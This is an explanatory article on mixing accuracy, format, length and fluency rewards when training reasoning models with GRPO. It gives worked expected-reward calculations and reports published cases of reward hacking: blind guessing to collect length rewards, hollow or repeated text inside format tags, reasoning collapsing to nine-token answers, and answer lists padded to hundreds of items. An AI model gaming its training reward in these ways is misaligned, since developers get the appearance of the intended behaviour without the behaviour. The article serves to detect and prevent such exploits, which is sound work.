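# Combining accuracy, format, length and fluency rewards when training reasoning models, and how models exploit the combination

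## How a reasoning model is trained on several rewards at once

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, often thousands of words long, before it gives an answer. Developers build much of this ability through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. The simplest reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, but developers often add smaller rewards for other qualities, such as putting the answer where a program can find it, keeping the response short, or writing text that a person can follow. Each added reward measures something easier to achieve than the quality the developer wants, so a model can sometimes get the reward without producing that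 quality.

### The training loop

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a probability distribution over its possible responses to a prompt. Training requires problems whose answers a program can check. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of complete responses, or rollouts. Sampling is random, so on a moderately difficult problem some rollouts reach the right answer and others do not. A verifier then scores each rollout. *PaperSearchQA* (2026), a paper on training models to search the scientific literature, lists the usual checks: an exact match against a reference answer, a numerical tolerance, or unit tests run on generated code. The accuracy reward is the term based on this check, typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

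The intermediate steps in a rollout are not graded separately. *PaperSearchQA* explains that a high reward raises the probability of all the text in the rollout and a low reward lowers it, regardless of how each part contributed to the result. If a rollout with a correct answer contains one decisive line of algebra and three paragraphs of padding, the update reinforces the padding too.

The quantity that sets the direction and size of each update is the advantage: how much better or worse a rollout scored than a baseline. Earlier methods trained a separate network to estimate that baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced, uses the average reward of the group instead, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) recounts. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1*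 (2025) defines the advantage of rollout $i$ as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma_r$ is their standard deviation. If four rollouts earn rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. (Software that divides by three rather than four when computing the standard deviation gets ±0.87.) If the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, the one success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58, so a correct answer has a larger effect on the update when it is rare. If all four rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The Allen Institute for AI drops such groups from the batch when it trains its open models, according to *Olmo 3* (2025).

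Some recent recipes, including *Olmo 3* and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages in the first example become ±0.5. The Allen Institute's reason for doing this in *Olmo 3* is that dividing gives extra weight to questions the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong.

Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first of the two models in *DeepSeek-R1*, repeated this loop for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 rollouts for each question. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Responses also grew steadily longer, although no term in the reward function rewarded longer responses.

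Clipping and a KL penalty both limit how far the policy moves. Clipping caps the effect of any one update. The KL penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It grows as the policy's probabilities for its text drift away from those of a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The penalty is meant to keep the policy near ordinary language while training increases its reward. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek used a small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps.

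Since then, the penalty has become less popular. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V3.2* that for mathematics a weak KL penalty, or none, can give better results. The Allen Institute removed it and found that this caused neither instability nor over-optimisation. That is a reasonable choice when the reward is a strict check of the answer, but weakening or removing the penalty also makes it easier for the policy to learn any odd behaviour that the rest of the reward happens to favour.

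### From one reward to a sum

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from January 2025, is a convenient historical starting point because its reward had just two terms, with equal weight:

$$R = \text{accuracy} + \text{format}$$

The format term rewarded the model for enclosing its reasoning in a designated pair of tags, which separates the reasoning from the answer and makes it easier to study. Suppose the accuracy and format terms are each worth 1, and a group contains a right answer with the tags, a right answer without them, a wrong answer with them and a wrong answer without them. The rewards are 2, 1, 1 and 0, and the advantages are about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The untagged right answer and the tagged wrong one get the same advantage because GRPO uses only the total reward. Once every rollout in a group has the tags, the format term adds the same amount to each reward, and subtracting the mean removes it,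 so only accuracy distinguishes the rollouts.

With more terms, the sum takes the form

$$R = w_a \cdot \text{accuracy} + w_f \cdot \text{format} + w_l \cdot \text{length} + w_q \cdot \text{fluency}$$

where the weights $w$ set how much each term counts. Everything after the accuracy term is an auxiliary term, and each one answers a practical complaint.

Format comes first because the verifier has to find an answer before it can compare it. Developers therefore ask the model to put its answer in a fixed place, such as inside a box at the end of a mathematical solution. The verifier scores a correct answer as a failure if it cannot locate it.

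Most length terms are penalties, because long responses are expensive to generate. When the Allen Institute trained its reasoning models, rollouts averaged more than 10,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and generating them dominated the cost. The 32-billion-parameter model needed 20 machines to produce text and 8 to learn from it, and those 8 sat idle three quarters of the time. Users also have to wait and pay for every token the finished model writes. *DLER* (2025), a paper on shortening reasoning, gives the general form as the correctness reward plus a length penalty, which either grows with the length of the response or cancels the reward of any response beyond a fixed limit.

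Readability is the hardest of the three to measure. DeepSeek-R1-Zero reasoned well but wrote badly, and sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one response. One remedy is a fluency reward, which is higher for text that a language model, here the reference model, gives high probability. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero's successor, DeepSeek-R1, with a simpler language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language.

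In *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026), which trains a model to search for information under a limit on its searches, accuracy has a weight of 0.5, tool use 0.3, format 0.15 and length 0.05. The length component runs from 0 down to −1, so an overlong response loses at most a tenth of what a correct answer earns. A length term can also reward matching a target length rather than being brief. *BudgetThinker* (2025) sums correctness, format and a length term that peaks when the response matches a requested number of tokens, and falls off faster for overshooting than for undershooting.

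### Which terms laboratories disclose

Length is the most common auxiliary reward term in recent technical reports. For reasoning and agent tasks, *DeepSeek-V3.2* combines an outcome reward with a length penalty and the language-consistency reward that DeepSeek introduced with R1. For open-ended requests, which have no reference answer, a second language model scores the response against a rubric written for that prompt.

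Developers of newer models also use the length term to offer different levels of reasoning effort. DeepSeek's next generation has three such levels, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the laboratory trained separate specialist models for them with GRPO, each with its own length penalty and maximum context. DeepSeek then merged more than ten specialists into one model by distillation, in which a student model learns to match its teachers' output probabilities on text the student writes. *Kimi K3* (2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also reports reinforcement learning at several levels of effort.

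In NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the reward depends on both correctness and the number of tokens only for prompts in a low-effort mode, which made up 2% of the reinforcement-learning prompts at first and 1% later. These prompts came from mathematics, science questions and, early on, competitive programming. The low-effort mode still improved across a wide set of benchmarks, so a length term can evidently affect behaviour well beyond the prompts it applies to. For another model, *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), the pressure to use fewer tokens came partly from the reward model that scored its responses, which had itself been trained with a penalty on reasoning.

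*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes five configurations for training a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA model, and reward shaping varies even within this one project. Two configurations have no shaping terms, while the other three use different mixtures of penalties for long turns, overlong responses and excessive persistence. In one run, a response loses reward only if it scored at or below its group's average and ran past 32,768 tokens. The penalty grows over the next 16,384 tokens to a maximum of 0.25, so a failed response of 40,960 tokens would lose 0.125 if the increase is linear. This rule gives a quick guess no advantage over a failed attempt of 30,000 tokens, which removes one incentive to give up early.

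Moonshot AI combines an outcome reward with a budget-control reward in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), and traces the use of token budgets to earlier models including *Kimi k1.5* (2025). The Allen Institute is the exception, because it tried a length-control verifier and did not find it useful for performance, so *Olmo 3* uses a separate check for each kind of task. It compares mathematics answers with a reference, runs test cases on code, checks whether responses meet a set of constraints for instruction following, and has a language model score chat responses between 0 and 1.

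All of these developers release their models' weights. Practice at the companies with the strongest closed models may well differ.

### Three outcomes of adding a term

An auxiliary term rewards a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the designer's goal. For example, token count is a proxy for efficient reasoning, and the share of words in one language is a proxy for readability. The proxy usually improves if training works at all. This improvement is weak evidence that adding the term was a good idea, because it is compatible with three quite different results.

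Moonshot AI's method, Toggle, shortens responses by alternating between two training phases. In one phase, a correct answer earns its reward only if the response fits within a token budget, though this limit applies only to problems that the policy already solves often enough. The other phase has no such budget. The company sets each problem's budget at the start of training, based on the lengths of the policy's correct responses. Applied to Kimi K2 Thinking, a model of about a trillion parameters, Toggle cut output by 25 to 30% with a negligible effect on performance. Much of the removed text was repeated checking and mechanical calculation.

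Whether a gain seems to come without a loss elsewhere depends on which tests the developer runs. Moonshot AI built Toggle because models it had trained under rigid token budgets often could not use the extra tokens when later given a larger budget, and fell back on truncated reasoning. A test at the original budget would not have revealed this problem.

In other cases the designer knowingly accepts lower performance in exchange for another quality. DeepSeek's own comparison showed that the language-consistency reward slightly lowered DeepSeek-R1's performance, but the laboratory kept it because people prefer reasoning they can read. It put performance first in DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, an experimental variant with a reduced length penalty, which reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The variant also had different training data, so its results do not isolate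 the penalty's effect on performance.

The third result is proxy gaming, also called reward hacking, in which the model raises the proxy through behaviour that does not serve the intended goal, or harms it. *HMPO* (2026), a paper on compressing reasoning, describes the standard case for length, in which a model under a naive penalty can earn the length reward by producing very short, wrong answers. The group-relative advantage makes this easier on hard problems, because when every rollout in a group is wrong, accuracy is 0 for all of them and length alone determines which ones the update favours.

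Accuracy can drop because the designer accepted a trade-off or because the model is gaming a reward, so a drop alone isn't enough to distinguish the two. The difference is whether the designer got what the reward term was meant to produce. DeepSeek accepted slightly lower performance in exchange for readable reasoning. When a model learns to guess, its developer gets fewer tokens but not more efficient reasoning.

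Experiments that vary one reward term and hold the rest fixed mostly use open models of about 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), for example, uses models of 1.5 and 7 billion. On the benchmark where the 7-billion-parameter model started lowest, ordinary GRPO raised accuracy from 39.4% to 44.7%, with responses averaging 12,540 tokens. The paper's length-aware reward raised it to 46.9%, with responses averaging 8,582 tokens. It is often unclear whether gains of this size, or the failures seen in similar experiments, carry over to models a hundred times larger.

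Large models also game their rewards. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models, which are networks that predict how good a response is, for R1's reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them during large-scale training. It did need them for general helpfulness, but used those preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, after finding that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking. Fixed rules avoid the errors of a learned reward model, but models can exploit them too. For example, a model can satisfy a rule that rewards using fewer tokens by guessing an answer in ten words.

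## Finding exploits on paper before training

A designer can often use arithmetic alone to predict that a model will guess to collect a length reward. The designer lists the easiest ways to earn each reward term, then compares their expected reward with that of a real attempt to solve the problem. If one of these shortcuts has the higher expected reward, training will tend to favour it.

The list of exploits is usually short. The easiest way to earn a format reward is to write the required tags with nothing useful between them. For a length reward that favours short responses, it is to stop at once, and for a fluency reward, it is to write stock phrases or repeat a sentence. For accuracy, the model can guess a likely answer, such as 0 or 1 in a mathematics problem, without any working. Behaviours that earn several rewards at once deserve the most attention. A blind guess after a pair of empty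 tags earns the full format and length rewards, and occasionally the accuracy reward too.

### A worked example

Suppose a reward has accuracy, format and length terms, each worth 1 if the response passes and 0 if it fails. On a moderately difficult question, honest reasoning is correct with probability 0.5, well formatted with probability 0.9 and within the length limit with probability 0.4. A blind guess is correct with probability 0.05 and always passes the other two tests. These numbers are invented, but a designer could estimate real ones by reading a few dozen of the model's responses. The expected rewards are

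$$\text{honest} = 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.8, \qquad \text{guess} = 0.05 + 1 + 1 = 2.05$$

so the guess wins, despite being wrong 95% of the time.

One remedy is to reduce the auxiliary weights. If format and length each have weight $w$ and accuracy keeps a weight of 1, honest reasoning earns $0.5 + 1.3w$ and the guess earns $0.05 + 2w$. The guess earns more when $w$ exceeds about 0.64 ($0.7w > 0.45$). On a hard question, where honest reasoning is correct only 10% of the time, the guess earns more when $w$ exceeds about 0.07 ($0.7w > 0.05$).

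| Auxiliary weight $w$ | Honest, moderate question | Honest, hard question | Blind guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.565 | 0.165 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.75 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.40 | 2.05 |

For any number of terms, let $a_h$ and $a_s$ be the accuracy of honest reasoning and of the shortcut, and let $h_k$ and $s_k$ be their average scores on auxiliary term $k$. The shortcut wins when

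$$\sum_k w_k (s_k - h_k) > w_a (a_h - a_s)$$

In words, the weighted auxiliary gain has to exceed the weighted accuracy lost. (Gating, which pays the auxiliary terms only for correct answers, would hold the guess to 0.15 even with every weight at 1.)

Writing the terms separately also shows which one most encourages guessing. In the example, the left side is $0.1w_f + 0.6w_l$, so most of the incentive to guess comes from length. With the format term alone and equal weights, as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward, guessing would win only on questions where honest accuracy was below 0.15. The format term encourages guessing more when honest work often breaks the format, as it did for the video model in *FrameThinker* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025), for which guessing was a low-risk way to earn the format reward.

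A single fixed weight can therefore be safe on easy questions and unsafe on hard ones, and averages over the training set hide the difference. Suppose half the questions are easy, with honest accuracy of 0.9, and half are hard, with honest accuracy of 0.1. Average accuracy is 0.5, so a designer using only averages would calculate a break-even weight of 0.64 and consider 0.3 safe. But the policy sees each question before it responds, so it can reason on the easy ones and guess on the hard ones. At a weight of 0.3, this mixed strategy earns 0.97 per question, compared with 0.89 for reasoning on every question. Overall accuracy falls only from 50% to 47.5%, so the developer might not notice that the model has stopped attempting half the problems.

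The calculation also somewhat favors honest reasoning, because it assumes that hard questions don't need longer responses. If honest reasoning met the length limit only 20% of the time on hard questions, the break-even weight for those questions would drop from 0.07 to about 0.056.

### The same check on self-driving cars

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied a similar test to published reward functions for self-driving cars. They compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. Of the nine reward functions for which they could calculate both totals, seven gave the car that crashed a higher total reward.

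They then calculated how often a car could crash before driving and staying parked earned the same expected reward. Even for the strictest of the nine reward functions, that crash rate was 2,000 times their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

Break-even points like these are easier to judge than weights. In the worked example, the guess and honest reasoning tie when honest accuracy equals $0.05 + 0.7w$. At a weight of 0.5, a blind guess therefore earns as much as a real attempt that succeeds 40% of the time. Few designers would choose that deliberately, though the weight itself may look moderate.

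### When a proxy is hackable

The paper check looks for a pair of behaviours that the proxy and the true goal rank in opposite orders. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made such pairs the basis of the first formal definition of reward hacking. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected reward of policy $\pi$. A true reward and a proxy are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

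$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')$$

If accuracy is the true goal, honest reasoning and the blind guess are such a pair whenever $w$ is above the break-even point.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does, but it becomes hackable if the robot can clean a room only some of the time. For example, a robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic four times in five is worth 1.8 to the owner, and a robot that cleans only the attic is worth 1, but the proxy gives the first robot 0.8 and the second 1.

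Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, which choose their actions with some probability, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The argument is short for policies that can remember a coin toss. If two rewards never disagree, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Choosing between these two policies with a biased coin can produce any value in between, so for any other policy, each reward has a bias that matches the policy's value. If the two biases differed, a coin with a bias between them would score higher than the policy under one reward and lower under the other. The biases must therefore be equal, so the two rewards rank all policies identically.

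A language model is a stochastic policy, so the theorem's strict condition applies to it. The theorem still holds if we consider only policies that score well on the proxy. But for a finite set of policies, such as a designer's list of behaviours, some proxy always exists that is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward. Passing the paper check shows that the reward ranks honest reasoning above everything on the list, but training searches a far larger space.

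The definition is very strict, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose $w$ is 0.05 and a policy loses one percentage point of accuracy but meets the length limit 30 percentage points more often. Its reward rises by 0.005, so this is a hackable pair, although many developers would be happy with the trade. A hackable pair also won't necessarily lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which optimising hand-built proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

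*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more forgiving definition, which compares the trained policy with a base policy. A proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under the base policy, but the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the base policy did. For a reasoning model, the natural base is the reference model. If that model starts at 30% accuracy, a run that ends in blind guessing at 5% is hacking by this definition, but a run that ends at 45% is not, even if it would have reached 50% without the length term.

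### Goals the reward leaves out

The check so far covers terms in the reward, but a designer also has to ask what the reward omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and gives a machine a proxy that includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources. They prove that if the machine's optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an included attribute, which would increase the proxy further, so the state would not be final.

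Their example is a system that recommends content, where the designer values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose each starts at 5, for a total of 20, and none can fall below 0. Maximizing a proxy that includes only revenue and engagement raises those two to about 7.07 each and reduces the other two to 0. The proxy rises from 10 to about 14.1, while the total value falls from 20 to about 14.1.

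When a reasoning model has a length limit, checking a result, stating an assumption and explaining a step all use scarce tokens, and the usual reward has no term for any of them. Training preserves these behaviors only to the extent that they raise accuracy or another rewarded term. Making a second list before training, of qualities that use tokens but have no reward term of their own, is therefore worthwhile.

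Under further conditions, another theorem shows, the loss becomes arbitrarily large. These conditions include diminishing returns, or something similar, and an attribute that the proxy omits and that can fall far enough. The result applies less well here because training runs stop after a limited number of steps and clipping slows changes to the policy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a person can avoid the loss by revising the proxy as the machine works, if the machine doesn't waste resources or move too fast. In practice, that means repeating the check during training with updated numbers.

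### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell identified a class of added rewards that provably do no harm. They were studying reward shaping, the practice of adding intermediate rewards to guide a learner. In a well-known failure a year earlier, two researchers had rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal without penalising it for driving away, and it learned to ride in circles. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of course slides on the 1999 paper, gives a numerical example of the problem. Each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 100, and each step in the right direction adds 3. A step forward and a step back together give a net reward of 1, so a learner that repeats them forever collects more reward than one that reaches the goal.

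The solution is to assign every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and to pay the change in potential at each step. As Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, state the result, a reward of the form

$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

never changes which policies are optimal. Here $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The bicycle now loses 3 for each step back, so circling no longer pays. Over a whole sequence of $T$ steps the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving

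$$\gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting state $s_0$ doesn't depend on the policy. In a task that never ends, the other term shrinks to zero if the potential is bounded. Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that in a task that does end, the final potential must not depend on the learner's actions. It is usually set to zero in every final state.

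Ordinary bonuses for format, length and fluency fail this last condition. Here the state is the text written so far. A format bonus would require a finished response with the tags to have a higher potential than one without them, which the condition rules out. The total of a per-token penalty depends on how many tokens the policy wrote, and a fluency reward depends on which tokens it chose. Giving a bonus only once stops a model from collecting it repeatedly, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that it can still change which sequences of actions score best.

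A format bonus that met the condition would be of little use here. It might add 0.2 when the model opened the tags, but it would have to subtract that 0.2 by the end of the response. Every rollout for a prompt would then receive the same total from the bonus, which would leave GRPO's advantages unchanged. Potential-based shaping can speed up learning only if the algorithm assigns credit to individual steps. *Length Value Model* (2026) proposes a version for such algorithms that uses a model's length predictions as the potential. It contrasts this with a direct length penalty, which changes the objective.

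A length penalty is usually meant to change the objective, since the developer wants shorter responses and not just faster learning. *SHAPE* (2026) gives up the original guarantee, arguing that it would also preserve the incentive to be verbose. It modifies the potential-based term to penalize long steps, and instead proves that every correct solution earns a higher reward than every incorrect one, regardless of length.

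That weaker guarantee rules out some bad rewards, but the expected-reward check is still needed. In the worked example with $w$ at 0.2, a correct response scores at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0.4. On the hard question, guessing still averages 0.45 while honest reasoning averages 0.36, because honest reasoning is usually wrong and often misses the auxiliary rewards too.

A bonus that lacks the potential form may still be harmless in a particular task. Ng, Harada and Russell showed only that no such bonus is safe in every environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a given task. If a model can answer a question correctly, briefly and in the right format, that response is best with or without the bonuses. Problems arise on questions where the model cannot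 yet do all three, and theorems about optimal policies don't cover those.

### What the check misses

A designer can compare only the behaviours on the list, and training produces others. To extend the list once training has begun, Knox and colleagues suggest taking a response that contains a suspicious behaviour, making the smallest edit that removes it, and scoring both versions. If the original scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole.

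The check also doesn't predict the order in which a model learns behaviours. Training can reinforce only behaviour that the policy samples. If one rollout in 1,000 is a blind guess, a group of 16 contains a guess less than 2% of the time. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used 512 rollouts per step, so a guess would still appear about once every two steps. A rare exploit may take longer to spread, but a long run can still sample it many times.

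The numbers in the check also change as the model improves. Suppose honest accuracy on some kind of question starts at 0.1 and would reach 0.5 with practice. With $w$ at 0.3, guessing earns 0.65, while honest reasoning earns 0.49 at the start and would earn 0.89 later. The weight would be safe for the finished model, but the policy may learn to guess before its accuracy rises that far, and then it no longer produces the reasoning attempts it could learn from.

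Failures have appeared both early and late in training. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) examined a reward that compares each response's length with those of others in its group, and found that training accuracy fell at first while total reward rose. In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) trained a chat model of 7 billion parameters with a reward only for longer responses. Quality, as measured by a separate, larger reward model, improved for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps, then declined for the rest of the run while the length reward kept rising. An earlier study reported more favourable results from rewarding length, but its training stopped after at most 400 steps.

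## Adding a format reward

A format reward is the easiest auxiliary reward to write, because a short program can check a response's layout without knowing the right answer. But empty tags can also pass this check, so a designer first has to decide whether to reward format at all.

### What a format check tests

Most checks use a regular expression, a pattern that the text must match. *ReSearch* (2025), which trains a model to search Wikipedia while it reasons, checks for the correct tags and a box around the answer. *Video-FLAIR* (2026), on reasoning about video, describes a stricter check. The response must open with a tag naming a reasoning mode, contain a reasoning block and an answer block, close with the matching mode tag, and have no text outside these tags. A response earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and a second term takes away 2 points for failing.

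Another program, the extractor, reads the answer. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, gives a strict extractor that returns an answer only if the response contains exactly one box with matching braces. Any other response counts as a failure. The extractor doesn't search the rest of the text for a likely number, because a policy could exploit such a search by producing text that merely looks like an answer. A mathematics library then compares the extracted answer with the correct one by value, so 1/2 matches 0.5.

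With a strict extractor, the accuracy reward already depends on format. Let $a$ be 1 if the answer is correct and $f$ be 1 if the response passes the format check. If the extractor requires the full format, the reward is

$$R = a f + w_f f$$

A correct answer in the right format earns $1 + w_f$, a wrong answer in the right format earns $w_f$, and any answer in the wrong format earns 0. Even when $w_f$ is 0, training still favors the format, because a correct answer earns nothing without it. A positive $w_f$ also rewards well-formatted wrong answers. This gives a policy that rarely answers correctly something to learn from, but it also makes many exploits possible.

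With a lenient extractor, which accepts the answer wherever it appears, the reward becomes $a + w_f f$. Only the $w_f f$ term then directly rewards the model for using the tags.

### How models pass the check without reasoning

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which the solver must work out which characters always lie and which always tell the truth. Under the early format rules, the model sometimes skipped the reasoning or put it inside the answer tags. It also guessed repeatedly, added irrelevant text, and went back to thinking after answering. Some responses filled the reasoning block by repeating the question or writing "thinking process here".

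The revised rules require each tag to appear exactly once and in the right order. The reasoning block must contain genuine reasoning, and the answer must be in a form the program can extract. Correct format earns 1 point and incorrect format loses 1. A correct answer then earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 1.5, and a missing or unreadable one loses 2. A well-formatted response totals 3 if it is right and −0.5 if it is wrong.

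Average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight characters rose from 19% to 89%. That gain came from the whole training recipe, so it doesn't show how much the stricter rules contributed. Xie and colleagues call the final reward "nearly unhackable", which seems optimistic, because a regular expression can check the number and order of tags but not whether the text between them is genuine reasoning.

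Loose format rules also cause trouble in much larger models. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a model of about a trillion parameters. The first format rule covered only the reasoning tags, and the model kept adding garbled text after its answer, so responses grew rapidly while the reward stayed flat. The replacement rule also required tags around the answer and required the response to end immediately after the closing tag. The developers used this stricter rule in every stage of training.

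Strict format rules can also lead a model to avoid steps it needs for a task, if each step must be formatted correctly. FrameThinker, a 7-billion-parameter video model trained by He and colleagues, answers questions about long videos by requesting frames from chosen segments. Each request is another chance to break the format. When the researchers added a format reward, the model's use of requests fell rapidly early in training.

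An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose each turn has a 90% chance of being well formed, and one malformed turn ends the attempt with no reward. Guessing immediately among four options takes one turn and earns an average accuracy reward of $0.9 \times 0.25 \approx 0.23$. Investigating for five turns has a 59% chance of staying well formed ($0.9^5$). If the answer is then correct half the time, investigating earns more, about 0.30. But if well-formed attempts also earn a format reward of 1, the average total is about 1.13 for guessing and only 0.89 for investigating.

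He and colleagues removed the format reward. They also tried giving a bonus for every use of an action, whether or not the answer was correct, and the model learned to repeat one simple action. Giving the bonus only for correct answers stopped this. Even then, the model sometimes reasoned about one part of the video and requested frames from another, so they added a rule-based consistency check that cancels the whole reward when this happens. The final model reached 76.1% on LongVideo-Reason, a benchmark for reasoning about long videos, using about 21 frames per question, while an earlier model had scored 72.0% using 512 frames.

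### The nine-token responses

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) report the clearest case of a model keeping the format and dropping the reasoning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict which of two research ideas would do better on a benchmark. A correct prediction earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 3. The reasoning tags and the label before the answer each earned 0.5 if present and lost 0.5 if missing.

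After about 23,000 training steps, the responses suddenly became much longer and the reward dropped sharply. The responses then shrank to nine tokens and stayed at that length, while the reward returned to its earlier level. Those nine tokens contained only the prediction and the rewarded format.

Test accuracy would not have revealed the problem. A model trained directly with this reward scored 72.7%, while a version that kept coherent reasoning scored 71.4%. A third version, fine-tuned to output only the prediction, scored 77.1%. Written reasoning apparently wasn't necessary for accuracy on this task, so the accuracy reward did little to preserve it. The format reward didn't preserve it either, since it was given for the tags whatever they contained. Changing the relative weights of the two rewards would not have solved this, because dropping the reasoning lowered neither of them.

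Mule and colleagues then penalised responses shorter than 600 characters and strengthened the KL penalty, which led the model to repeat three or four sentences before its prediction. Fine-tuning the model on example explanations before reinforcement learning worked better, and the explanations stayed coherent through later training. With another variant of GRPO, however, the explanations shrank and often became superficial even after this fine-tuning. For example, the model preferred an idea because it was "more recent" when the prompt gave no dates.

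### When the format allows several answers

A format that permits several answers can also make the accuracy reward easy to exploit. Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025), in *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, trained medical models to produce ranked lists of possible answers, as a doctor lists possible diagnoses. One version of the reward gave full credit if the correct answer appeared anywhere on the list. Another gave $1/r$ when the correct answer was at position $r$.

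Adding an item to the end of a list never lowers either reward, and if the correct answer isn't on the list yet, each new item is another chance to include it. Four of the models that Taveekitworachai and colleagues trained with these rewards produced lists averaging more than 700 items. The researchers suggest that this may partly reflect repetition near the end of the list and a falling probability of stopping. A model previously trained with reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions didn't develop the problem.

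The model exploited the correctness reward here, since the separate format check covered only the reasoning tags. Removing that check had little effect. In the multiple-choice version, accuracy was 39.34% with it and 39.56% without it. In a related exploit, when the task called for one short answer, the model often put several in the same box because the reward accepted any response whose answer contained the correct text.

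### Format alone, accuracy alone and a mixture

A small controlled experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct three times, changing only the mixture of rewards. Each run used 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, with eight rollouts per prompt. The prompt asked the model to solve each problem step by step and put the answer in tags.

The accuracy reward accepted the correct number anywhere in the response. To measure accuracy separately, the experimenter took the last number in each response as the answer. The table gives the values before training and after 100 steps.

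| Reward | Format compliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 |
| Accuracy only | 0.390 → 0.062 | 0.258 → 0.335 |
| 0.7 accuracy + 0.3 format | 0.390 → 0.838 | 0.258 → 0.325 |

By step 20 of the format-only run, compliance was already 0.968 and accuracy had dropped to 0.060. In the accuracy-only run, the model largely stopped using the tags, which the lenient reward didn't require. Combining the two rewards improved both measures, and accuracy rose almost as much as in the accuracy-only run.

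The experiment used one random seed and only 50 evaluation problems, so the difference between 0.335 and 0.325 means very little. The fall to 0.025 is much less likely to be due to chance.

The mixture probably worked in part because the model could already solve about a quarter of the problems. On problems it never solves, format alone would determine the advantages. Verma says developers often complain of this result, where the format reward reaches 1.0 while accuracy stays at exactly zero. His remedy is gating, which gives no reward for a well-formatted wrong answer.

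### The case for leaving format out

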